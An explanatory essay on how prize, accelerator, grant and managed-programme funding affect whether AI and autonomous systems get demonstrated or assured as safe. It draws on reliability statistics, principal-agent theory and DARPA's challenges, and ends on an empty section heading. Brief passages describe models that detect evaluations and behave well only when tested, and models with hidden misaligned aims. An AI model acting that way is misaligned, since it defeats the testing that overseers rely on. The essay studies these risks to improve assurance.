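# How the structure of innovation funding shapes which AI safety properties get built

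## What is the difference between demonstrating a capability and assuring it, and how do governments pay for each?

Governments pay for new technology in several ways. An agency can promise a prize to whoever meets a published goal, or run an accelerator that gives young firms small awards, advice, and introductions to customers and investors. It can also make awards to small businesses, commission research from teams it chooses, or give grants to scientists for their own ideas. These methods differ in what recipients have to show, since a prize entrant has to win while a grant holder usually has to publish.

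AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing harm through mistakes, attacks or unintended aims. They try to build systems with particular properties, such as resistance to attack, and look for evidence that the systems have them. Governments fund some of this work, in much the same ways they fund other technology.

Prizes and accelerators seem well suited to funding demonstrations that a system can do something. Safety depends mostly on showing that a system will not do certain things, which requires different evidence. The choice of funding method may therefore affect which safety properties researchers build.

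### One success against every case

A demonstration is evidence that a system can do a task, because the system has done it at least once under stated conditions. If a driverless car crosses a desert, that shows it can cross that desert, even if it breaks down on later attempts.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will stay within stated limits across the conditions in which people will use it. "This car will not hit a pedestrian" is a claim about every street, weather condition and pedestrian the car will meet. One collision would refute it, even after many safe trips. In practice, engineers settle for a weaker claim, such as a very low collision rate, but it still covers all the conditions of use.

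Assurance is feasible only under stated conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US defence setting, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system operating within its defined scope will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. That confidence has to last throughout the system's lifecycle, which is demanding for AI because developers keep changing the software.

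### How many clean trials it takes

Trials can support a claim about failure rates, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose a system fails on any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean trials that a system with failure rate p would have passed them all no more than 5% of the time:

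(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. This means that n clean trials put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A bound of one in a hundred needs about three hundred clean trials, and a bound of one in a million needs about three million.

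In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to cars. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

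That is the easier case because it assumes the cars never kill anyone. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Common failures are much easier to test for. Showing that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries, 77 per 100 million miles, would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or about two months of driving.

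Aircraft software has to meet a far stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy of such a system, run continuously, would take over a million years on average to fail once. Ten thousand copies would take 114 years. They also checked whether testers could shorten this by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six real programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

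Waymo's taxi service has since come close to the RAND mileage, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The taxis also drove these miles after Waymo had decided to put them on the road. Waymo relies on a written safety case for that decision, which it completes before releasing each new configuration.

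### When the trials mislead

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Both assumptions often fail.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied reliability testing when trials resemble one another. In some scenarios, a record with no failures supports less confidence than a record with a few, because a long run without failures can mean that the testers kept repeating the same easy situation. They also found that each additional failure sharply raises the amount of testing needed to support a reliability claim.

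Software updates also limit how far test results apply. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the version of the software that the claim covers. Waymo's total combines several releases, which is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service as a whole but makes the total much less useful for judging the next release.

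Attackers break the second assumption deliberately. Results from a million ordinary inputs are little evidence of how a system will handle the one input an attacker searches for. AI models can also break the assumption without any attacker. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can tell an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind add almost no evidence about how it will behave in deployment.

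### What can stand in for trials

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power faced this problem decades ago and responded by examining how their systems worked internally. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that "on its own, testing is insufficient" where very high confidence is required, and they ask for a thorough understanding of how the critical parts work. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, list the design, the development process, prior experience and formal analysis as sources of evidence alongside testing.

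Formal verification gives the strongest assurance. It is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a system meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. Its weak point is the specification. Engineers can specify exactly that a program never reads outside its memory, but nobody has an equally exact specification for an assistant that never misleads its user.

Design analysis traces how each part could fail and what would happen next. Red-team testing, in which people try to break the system on purpose, finds faults far more efficiently than random trials, but it gives no failure rate, and a red team may find nothing simply because it was weak. Monitoring the system in use catches some of the faults that these methods miss. The US defence research agency DARPA built its *Assured Autonomy* research programme around "continual assurance", in which engineers give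 provisional assurance at design time, then keep checking and updating it as the system and its surroundings change. DARPA's stated reason was that widely used machine-learning techniques lacked the mathematics to guarantee correct behaviour.

These kinds of evidence can also reduce the number of trials needed. An assessor who already has good reason to expect a low failure rate needs fewer miles without a failure to confirm it, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes a cautious statistical method that can make the total feasible. But for the extreme reliability that people want from cars, the other evidence would have to justify very strong beliefs before testing began, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

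An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It breaks a main claim, such as "this reactor will shut down safely if it loses power", into narrower claims that together imply it. Each narrower claim comes with evidence and an explanation of why that evidence is enough. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

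Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for advanced AI have lost much of the original method. AI developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because they tested it and found nothing alarming. Aircraft makers argue from engineering decisions made throughout development, and test flights without crashes are only part of their case. If Feakins and colleagues are right, an AI developer can write a safety case that offers little more than a set of demonstrations.

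Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should skip safety cases and concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk from the start of development. They accept that a bad safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. The method is also harder to apply to AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, while an AI model's behaviour varies with the prompt and its risks change whenever someone fine-tunes it.

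### Which safety properties a machine can score

Calibrated uncertainty is the easiest of the main AI safety properties to score. When a calibrated system reports 90% confidence in its answers, about nine in ten of them are right, and a computer can check this wherever the true answers are available.

Robustness means that a system keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data. Software can score it on any fixed set of altered inputs, but the score covers only the alterations that someone thought to include. Software can also measure correct behaviour under attack by counting how many known attacks succeed, but that score goes out of date as attackers invent new attacks.

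Auditability means that an outsider can work out what a system did and why. Software can score only part of this. It can confirm that the logs exist, but investigators would need to test whether they can find the cause of an accident from those logs.

The absence of hidden misaligned aims is the hardest property to assure. A computer can count bad actions during a test, but a model that recognised the test would behave well and score perfectly. Organisers could plant a secret aim in a model and score teams on finding it. A win would demonstrate that the team's method can find one planted aim, but it would not provide assurance that an ordinary model has no hidden misaligned aims.

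A funder who insists on objective scoring does not automatically exclude assurance, because machine scoring is not limited to demonstrations. A computer can check a formal proof entirely mechanically, and the proof covers every case in its specification.

### Five ways of paying

Economists separate push funding, which pays for work in advance, from pull funding, which pays for results afterwards. Prizes are the clearest example of pull funding. The table gives the usual form of each instrument, though individual schemes vary. In the US Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, the agency writes a tightly specified request for conventional topics, while firms propose their own ideas for open topics.

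| Instrument | Who sets the goal | When the money arrives | What counts as success | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | The sponsor, in published rules | After the result | The first or best entry under the scoring rule | Judges or an automatic scorer |
| Accelerator | The firm, within the sponsor's theme | Mostly early, in small sums | A working prototype, then a customer or investor | Programme staff, then customers and investors |
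| SBIR award | The agency (conventional) or the firm (open) | In phases: a small award, then a larger one | Proof of concept, then a developed product | Agency reviewers |
| Managed programme | A programme manager | In stages, with points at which the manager can stop the work | Passing the programme's own tests | The manager, often with a separate test team |
| Research grant | The researcher, within the funder's call | Mostly in advance | New knowledge, usually in papers | Expert reviewers, mainly before the award |

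Sponsors also decide which problems suit a prize before anyone writes a scoring rule. The National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020) summarises a 2019 workshop where speakers described how this is done. A former European Commission official said that one test for using a prize in the EU's research programme was whether judges could verify the results against objective standards. Nesta, a British organisation that runs prizes, starts by asking whether there is a clear goal. Jason Crusan, drawing on experience at NASA, said that prizes work best when the government can describe a specific problem and private demand could help pay for solving it. Assurance of a self-contained program could meet these criteria, but all of them would be hard to meet for the problem of showing that a model has no hidden aims.

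### The claim, and what would count against it

The hypothesis is that prizes and accelerators reward demonstration over assurance. For the same technology and eventual buyer, they should produce systems with more impressive abilities but weaker evidence of safety than a managed programme would. One reason to expect this is what economists call the multitask problem, in which rewarding a measurable task tends to draw effort away from one that is hard to measure.

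A prize that paid for assurance and got it would be strong evidence against the claim. So would managed programmes and grants that produced as little assurance as prizes did. That second result would suggest that the lack of assurance comes from a lack of demand, since the method of funding may hardly matter if no buyer of the technology asks for proof of safety.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) concede in *Assurance 2.0* that traditional assurance has a reputation for being expensive and slowing innovation, but they argue that more rigorous assurance, built into the design from the start, can help innovation. If they are right, a team competing for a prize has its own reasons to do the safety work, and innovation and assurance conflict less than supposed.

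All of this is hard to settle from the available records, because most evaluations of funding programmes never measured assurance. When an evaluation of DARPA, SBIR or the UK's Defence and Security Accelerator mentions no safety evidence, the firms may have produced none, or the evaluators may not have asked about it.

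## Why would economic theory expect prizes to favour what can be measured?

Economic theory gives some idea of what evaluators would have found if they had measured assurance. The most relevant part is the multitask problem, which economists worked out for ordinary jobs.

### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about teachers' pay. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may work harder, but they may also neglect what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and clear writing. Factory workers paid by the piece can likewise make more pieces by taking less care over quality or wearing out the machines.

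The model has a principal, who pays, and an agent, who works. In a prize contest, these are the sponsor and a competing team. The agent divides effort among several tasks. The principal sees only a signal of the effort on each task, equal to that effort plus random noise, and pays a fixed fee plus a rate for each unit of each signal.

Noise matters because the agent dislikes risk. An agent whose pay depends partly on luck wants a higher average to make up for it, and the principal ends up bearing that cost. When the tasks do not affect one another, the best rate for each task is

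α = B / (1 + ρcσ²)

where B is the value to the principal of a little more effort, ρ is the agent's dislike of risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Without noise, the rate equals the full value of the effort. As the noise grows, the rate falls towards zero, however much the principal values the task.

Measures of assurance are often very noisy, because a contest rarely has time for enough trials to distinguish a system that fails rarely from one that fails much more rarely. The sponsor then has no basis for paying more to the makers of the more reliable system.

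Tasks usually affect one another because they compete for the agent's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time. With a bonus, the builder would put all their effort into speed, because they would earn nothing extra for attention to detail. This holds even if the builder does not mind risk.

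The result depends on the builder taking enough pride or pleasure in the work to do some of it without a bonus, because otherwise a fixed fee would produce no work.

### A worked example

A simpler version without noise shows how a prize can reduce assurance without anyone intending it. A team puts effort a₁ into capability and a₂ into assurance. It gains r₁ for each unit of capability and r₂ for each unit of assurance. The prize sets r₁, while r₂ comes from elsewhere, such as professional pride or the hope of a cautious customer. The team's cost is

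½(a₁² + a₂²) + γa₁a₂

The number γ, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. Work on one task makes the other harder if γ is positive and easier if γ is negative.

The team keeps adding effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it earns, which means r₁ = a₁ + γa₂ and r₂ = a₂ + γa₁. Solving the two equations together gives

a₁ = (r₁ − γr₂) / (1 − γ²) and a₂ = (r₂ − γr₁) / (1 − γ²)

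The table keeps r₂ at 1 and raises only the reward for capability.

| Reward for capability (r₁) | Capability, γ = 0.5 | Assurance, γ = 0.5 | Capability, γ = −0.5 | Assurance, γ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

When the tasks compete, doubling the reward for capability triples the work on capability and ends the work on assurance. The team still cares about assurance as much as before, but each hour spent on it now takes too much away from capability. When the tasks help each other, the same prize raises assurance by a third. If γ were zero, the prize would leave assurance unchanged.

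The example also gives the best size for the reward. Suppose a unit of capability is worth b₁ to the sponsor and a unit of assurance is worth b₂. Without noise, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is r₁ = b₁ − γb₂. If γ is 0.5, a sponsor who values each at 2 should offer only 1 for capability, because raising the reward reduces assurance. If γ is −0.5, the sponsor should offer 3, which is more than the capability is worth, because the reward also increases assurance.

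### Whether safety work helps or hinders

So the case against prizes depends on the sign of γ, and none of the prize studies described below estimates it. The sign probably varies with the kind of assurance and with when the team does the work.

Some safety work helps a team to win. Simulators, logs and automated tests let engineers find faults quickly, and a team that wants its car to finish the course would build them anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that assurance can help innovation when engineers build it in from the start, which amounts to claiming that γ is negative. Other safety work, such as writing an argument for an outside assessor or testing for weather that the contest will not include, does not improve the score and takes time away from making the car faster. A fixed deadline makes this worse because the team cannot take longer.

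If a team keeps improving its system until the night before the contest, much of the evidence it gathered on earlier versions no longer applies to the final one.

A rule that deducts points for crashes raises r₂, the reward for assurance, but does not change γ. Either a negative γ or a well-written rule could produce a reliable winner, and a spectator could not tell which was the cause.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe remedies other than changing the rate of pay for a task. One is to divide the work, so that some people do the tasks that are easy to measure and others do the rest. For example, a funder could offer a prize for building a system and pay a separate team a fixed fee to examine it. The builders would then have no assurance work to neglect, though they might still produce a design that is hard to examine.

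Another remedy is ownership. Fast-food chains gave almost no explicit incentives to the managers of restaurants they owned, while franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. Owning the restaurant discourages a franchisee from running it down for quick profit, which such strong incentives might otherwise encourage. Prize teams often own what they build. Galasso, Mitchell and Virág (2018), in *A theory of grand innovation prizes*, note that large innovation prizes typically let the winner take out patents as well. A team that hopes to sell its system to careful buyers therefore has a reason to make it safe even if the rules ignore safety, though a university team that will disband after the final has much less reason to do so.

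### What competition adds

The agent in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model works alone, whereas teams competing for a prize are paid by rank. Lazear and Rosen (1981) showed in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* that pay by rank can produce the same efficient effort as pay by output when workers do not mind risk.

Contests also solve a contracting problem for sponsors. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, explains that ordinary research contracts often fail because the buyer cannot observe the researchers' inputs and a court cannot verify the results. A sponsor can instead promise a fixed sum to whichever entry it values most, and the promise is credible because the sponsor must pay the same sum whichever entry wins.

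A contest removes the need to prove quality to a court, but the judges still have to recognise which entry is best. If they can rank entries by capability but cannot see differences in assurance, the ranking will reflect capability alone.

Winner-take-all payment also encourages gambling. Suppose a team can enter a reliable design that always scores 70, or a risky one that scores 100 three times in ten and 20 otherwise. The risky design averages only 44. Against one rival with the risky design, the reliable design wins 70% of the time, while copying the rival would win half the time. Against nine such rivals, the reliable design wins only if all nine fail, which happens about 4% of the time, while copying them would win 10% of the time. In this example, the risky design gives the team a better chance of winning once it faces six or more rivals who use it.

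The sponsor may not mind, because it can keep the best entry and discard the rest. With ten risky entries, there is a 97% chance that at least one scores 100, but the design that produced that score still fails seven times in ten. A winning run in a crowded contest is the best of many attempts, so it is weaker evidence of reliability than the same run by a team that entered alone.

Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, found that giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most total effort when luck plays a modest role, but that shared prizes produce more when extreme luck is common, as it is in sales of creative and innovative products. Sponsors could therefore raise effort in such cases by sharing the money, but teams would still put that effort into whatever the judges score.

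In Taylor's model, crowding a contest also reduces each researcher's effort, because each has a smaller chance of winning, so a sponsor should limit entry. In *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, Che and Gale (2003) studied buyers who cannot verify effort or quality and cannot charge suppliers for taking part. For a large class of contests, they found that the best design is an auction with just two suppliers, who develop their innovations and then bid the prizes they want.

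Rivalry also gives teams a reason to keep their methods secret, at least until the contest ends. Assessors who want to know how the critical parts of a system work need the information that a team would least like to leak. Records of failures are also useful to rivals, since they show which approaches to avoid. A sponsor can require teams to disclose this material to the judges under confidentiality rules, but it then has to pay people to read it.

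Finally, prize money arrives after the work is done. A team without savings or investors has to drop out or never enters, however good its ideas. Teams that do enter have good reason to spend as little as possible on anything that won't improve their score.

A follow-on contract could change these incentives. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) models a buyer who wants a new idea and then wants someone to implement it efficiently. In the model, the buyer should rely mainly on a follow-on contract, favouring the innovator for that contract when the idea is valuable enough, and use a cash prize as a supplement. For technology where safety matters, the buyer can also refuse to sign the contract until it has seen the evidence it needs for real use, an advantage the model does not consider.

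### Research that will probably fail at first

Much of the work on assuring AI systems has no established method. A funder who wants new methods has to persuade researchers to try things that will probably fail.

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models this as a choice over two periods. A researcher can use a known method or try a new one, and each attempt either succeeds or fails. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but one success would show that it is better than the known one.

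Trying the new method can be worthwhile even though it will probably fail the first time. Suppose the known method succeeds half the time, while the new one has a 40% chance of success, which would rise to 80% after one success. A researcher who uses the known method in both periods expects one success. One who tries the new method, and returns to the known one if it fails, expects 0.4 successes in the first period. In the second, the researcher expects 0.32 from cases where the new method worked (0.4 × 0.8) and 0.3 from cases where it did not (0.6 × 0.5). The total is 1.02, slightly more than the known method alone would produce.

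A funder who cuts off support after a failure would push the researcher back to known methods. Manso finds that the best contract for exploration tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, while paying well for later success. Someone who does badly at first and well later should earn more than someone who does the reverse. The funder also needs to commit to long-term pay and give timely feedback. Ordinary pay for performance works well when the task is to repeat known methods.

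A prize partly fits this description, because it rewards success at the end and doesn't penalise a team for failing two years before the final. But it provides no income in the meantime and gives the team only one chance, on a fixed date, so only a team with other support can fail early without much harm.

Assurance also includes both exploration and repetition. Inventing a way to detect hidden aims in an AI model is exploration, which calls for patient funding. Running a thousand established tests on a new release is closer to repetition, so a funder could reasonably pay for it by results.

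### The evidence on patient funding

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested these ideas by comparing two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research charity, supports "people, not projects", usually for five years at a time and with at least one renewal. If it drops a scientist, it keeps paying for two more years. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, typically gave project grants for three to five years, with objectives set in advance and renewals that were hard to win after a failure.

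The researchers began with 73 scientists whom the Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and a comparison group of 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards but still depended on public grants. They removed people with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 appointees and 348 others. They then weighted the comparison group to resemble the appointees before appointment, and compared how much each group's output changed afterwards.

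Appointment raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, the number among the most cited 5% by 55%, and the number among the top 1% by 97%. The gap opened only four or five years after appointment, so a three-year evaluation would have missed it.

The appointees also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Manso's theory would predict this if they were taking more risks, and it would be hard to explain if the Institute had simply picked the best scientists without affecting their work. The overlap between their later and earlier research topics was about 10% smaller than in the comparison group.

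The Institute did not choose scientists at random, so it may have picked people who were about to branch out anyway. Its appointees also had generous budgets and published no more per dollar. Both schemes are push funding, so the study supports patience in funders but provides little evidence about prizes. It measured success by citations, but a paper can be highly cited even if the method it describes later proves unreliable.

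### When a prize should beat a grant

With push funding, the sponsor takes the risk that the work will fail, and it has to choose a good team and trust that team to work hard. With pull funding, the teams take that risk and the sponsor pays only for success. The sponsor does not need to know in advance which teams are good or which method will work, but it does need to know what counts as success.

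A prize should therefore do better than a grant when the sponsor can describe and check everything it cares about but does not know who can deliver it, when entrants can fund their own work, and when it helps to have many teams try different methods. A grant should do better when important parts of the work are hard to check and the researchers care about doing those parts well. That advantage shrinks if the funder renews grants by counting papers, because researchers then put more effort into publishing and less into the work that is hard to measure.

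Burstein and Murray (2016), in *Innovation Prizes in Practice and Theory*, found no satisfying justification for prizes in either the economic or the policy literature. Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, argues that the usual stories about the longitude prize and other famous awards are inaccurate and potentially misleading. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that runs prizes, accepts that systematic evidence on whether they cause innovation is still emerging, partly because prizes differ so much from one another.

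### A prize for efficient cars

*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) compares the theory with one large competition, the Progressive Insurance Automotive X PRIZE. The competition offered $10 million for clean cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol and that a manufacturer could produce commercially. The researchers observed events, interviewed teams and organisers, and surveyed participants.

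The competition met one of the conditions very well, because it attracted people whom a grant agency would never have found. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 136 vehicles were entered by 111 teams, which included garage inventors, families and high schools as well as start-ups. Murray said economists would be horrified by the duplication, but that a sponsor who does not know what the solution looks like may welcome it.

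Describing success in advance proved much harder. Fuel economy is easy to measure, yet the organisers had to change the competition after it began, splitting it into two divisions and adding two races. Murray and colleagues concluded that theorists had underestimated how complex it is to define a prize's purpose and had overlooked the work of governing it. Teams mostly accepted the changes. In *Prizes and Grants*, a comment on a related study by Burstein and Murray, Masur (2014) argues that they did so because they considered the process fair. He doubts that companies competing for large profits would be as forgiving.

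Most teams relied on money from their members, friends and family, and having to finance themselves excluded some teams. In *The incentives and disincentives of innovation prizes*, Bhushan surveyed teams that had dropped out and found that they had seen the competition as a way to attract funding but could not raise enough to continue. They remained enthusiastic about prizes in general.

The simple model fits the entrants' motives less well. Together they spent far more than the prize was worth, and three teams each spent more than they could have won. Many said that winning was not a major motive, and mentioned publicity, new markets and fun. If cash matters this little, a bigger prize might not draw much effort away from assurance, but publicity can still do so, because winning a race is more likely to attract reporters than checking a car's brakes. Teams hoping to sell cars had more reason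 to care about safety.

The rules covered fuel economy, but the cars also had to pass tests of safety, emissions, durability and range, according to Western Washington University's *Progressive Insurance Automotive X PRIZE to Award up to $10 Million*. A sponsor can therefore make safety a condition of winning. Such a test gives teams a reason to reach the required standard, but no reason to exceed it or to gather evidence about conditions outside the test. Murray's team judged the prize by its success in producing innovation, so the study doesn't show whether the cars were safer than a grant programme's would have been.

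### NASA's contests for complex systems

Most research on contests concerns consumer products or early designs, which are simpler than the systems that need serious assurance. *Towards a Better Understanding of Solving Complex Problems Through Innovation Contests* (Vrolijk, 2022) is based on several years of research into NASA's contests for engineered systems. One contest, for 3D-printed habitats, moved from designs to printed structural parts and then to construction.

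These contests involved far more contact between sponsor and entrants than the theoretical models allow for. NASA's experts shaped the problem using what they knew about possible solutions and likely entrants. Entrants sometimes reformulated the problem to use their own expertise, which gave NASA useful solutions. Both sides exchanged knowledge and formed long-term partnerships. Through this contact, the sponsor can learn how a system works as well as how it scores, which makes secrecy less of an obstacle. The contact also makes the contest more like a managed programme, with much of the cost and expert judgement that a prize is supposed to avoid.

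Vrolijk also found that teams interested in business opportunities in NASA's industry were more likely to win and responded strongly to non-cash rewards. These teams have the most to gain from later customers, so those customers' demands could affect their safety work more than the prize does. A team that expects space agencies to demand evidence of reliability has reason to start collecting it during the contest, while a team whose customers only want to see the machine work can sell it without that evidence.

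## What did DARPA's prize challenges reward?

DARPA has offered prizes for driverless vehicles and for software that repairs security flaws, two technologies in which safety matters a great deal. Its first races rewarded reaching the finish line. Later contests included safety in the scoring, which makes them a good test of what a prize can get teams to build.

### Two races across the desert

On 13 March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle on a desert route from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. DARPA's early rules ranked vehicles by "corrected time", their time on the route adjusted for penalties and credits. None of the 15 finalists finished, and DARPA did not award the prize. The best vehicle covered 7.32 miles, according to Wikipedia's *DARPA Grand Challenge (2005)*.

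The agency doubled the prize and held a second race on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's was the fastest at 6 hours and 53 minutes, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) describes a course that nobody could drive in advance and that had no moving obstacles. Keeping the course unfamiliar made the race a better demonstration, because teams could not tune their vehicles to each bend. But without moving obstacles, the race did not show how a vehicle would behave near people or traffic.

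### A race with traffic rules

In the third race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, vehicles had to complete simulated supply missions safely in a mock urban area, covering 60 miles in under six hours while obeying traffic laws. In its announcement, DARPA called safe operation in traffic essential to military plans for driverless vehicles, so it needed a way to score a safety property.

DARPA's Urban Challenge used human judges. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that 35 semifinalists went through more than a week of qualifying races, and that 150 officials carried the California Driver Handbook. The Nuit Blanche blog post *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) lists the technical criteria, including speed limits, stop lines, collisions, following distance and giving way at intersections. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It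 Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) explains that DARPA converted penalties for dangerous driving into extra time.

| Race | Course | First prize | Finalists | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Desert | $1 million, unclaimed | 15 | 0 |
| 2005 | Desert, 132 miles | $2 million | 23 | 5 |
| 2007 | Mock urban area, 60 miles | $2 million | 11 | 6 |

Officials chose the winner of DARPA's 2007 challenge after spending the night reviewing each team's infractions and run times. Carnegie Mellon won, and Stanford took the $1 million second prize. The order in which the cars crossed the line did not decide the result, and DARPA's own accounts disagree about it. The archived account has Stanford's car a minute ahead of Carnegie Mellon's, while a later page has Carnegie Mellon's ahead by 19 minutes.

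In the multitask model's terms, the time penalties raised the reward for careful driving. But a fast enough car could commit an infraction, take the penalty, and still win. DARPA had a stronger sanction for serious cases. A chase car followed each robot, and its driver could pause the robot or kill its engine by radio.

### The collision between Talos and Skynet

Four and a half hours into the race, MIT's car, Talos, and Cornell's car, Skynet, collided at low speed. Both went on to finish. Members of the two teams then reconstructed the accident together from the cars' logs.

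Skynet was turning at an intersection beside concrete barriers. Its software had drawn the lane too narrowly, so small sensor errors made the way ahead look blocked. It braked, detected a nonexistent obstacle, and reversed. Talos was waiting behind it, but a mapping bug had made Talos's lane three metres too wide, so it drove around the queue instead of staying in line.

Talos's software classified objects as still or moving, without trying to recognise cars, and counted anything slower than three metres per second as still. Skynet was moving forward at half that speed, so Talos treated it as stationary and planned a path close to its front. Skynet ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane it had defined for itself.

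Earlier tests had helped shape this behaviour. During a visit from DARPA officials in June 2007, Talos briefly lost track of a car, mistook it for a new arrival and drove out of turn. In response, MIT stopped trying to make Talos recognise cars, and the replacement method worked well until Talos encountered a slow car. Both teams had also tuned their cars to get into lane quickly, which helped in a qualifying test with heavy oncoming traffic, but the collision happened on a one-way road with no oncoming traffic.

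Fletcher and colleagues think most of the causes were hard trade-offs in perception and planning, and that only the mapping bug was a simple mistake. They also think the robots drove predictably and safely on the whole. They list two collisions and five close calls. In at least three of the close calls, DARPA's drivers paused one or more of the cars. One chase driver mounted the kerb to stay clear of Skynet, although there was room to pass on the road.

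The race covered too few miles to provide much assurance. The eleven cars would have driven 660 miles in total if each had completed 60 miles, but five did not finish. By the rule of three, 660 miles without a collision would have put a 95% upper bound on the collision rate of about one every 220 miles, and that calculation treats eleven different designs as one. For a single car that finished without a collision, the bound would be one every 20 miles.

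### Why the safety evidence took so long

Kalra and Paddock published their estimate of 275 million miles in 2016, nine years after the Urban Challenge. Waymo's taxis first came close to that distance in 2026, more than 18 years after the race.

The races need not have caused this delay. A fleet of 100 cars that started the day after the Urban Challenge, and drove day and night without killing anyone, would have needed until the spring of 2020 to show with 95% confidence that its death rate matched that of human drivers. No car in the race was ready to start such a test, and a managed programme would have needed just as much driving. DARPA also had to find out whether driverless cars could work at all before asking how rarely they would fail. DARPA credits its races with helping to create the research community that made fleets of such cars a near certainty a decade later. If that is right,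 the races may have helped produce the safety evidence sooner.

Design analysis is a fairer test of the races because teams could do it without a fleet of cars. A sponsor could have asked each team for a written account of how its car might fail, but the time penalties gave teams no reason to write one unless it helped them finish. A university team might not have written one under a grant either, since it never meant to put its prototype on public roads. Without a managed programme that built the same cars for the same purpose, we cannot tell whether the prize format or the cars' purpose explains any lack of such analysis.

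### A prize for repairing software

In software security, DARPA made the safety property itself the goal. Its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, was a contest between programs that found and repaired security flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an attack-and-defence game, played on specially made software, in which each program tried to break into its opponents' software while protecting its own. Patches therefore had to survive real attacks, but only in an artificial setting.

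The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025, moved to real open-source software, such as the network tool Wireshark. Organisers planted most of the flaws, but teams could also score by finding flaws that were already there. Teams could now use language models, and DARPA allowed no human intervention once a round had begun.

The contest combined pull funding with push funding. Seven of 42 teams got through the semifinal, and each received $2 million for another year of work, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a security company and one of the seven finalists. These payments totaled $14 million, compared with $8.5 million in prizes for the final. DARPA (2025) put the total for the challenge at more than $29 million. The finalists also had budgets for computing and AI models, and three unscored practice rounds. Few of them probably had to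 work for years without income, which is a common problem in prize contests.

### How the points worked

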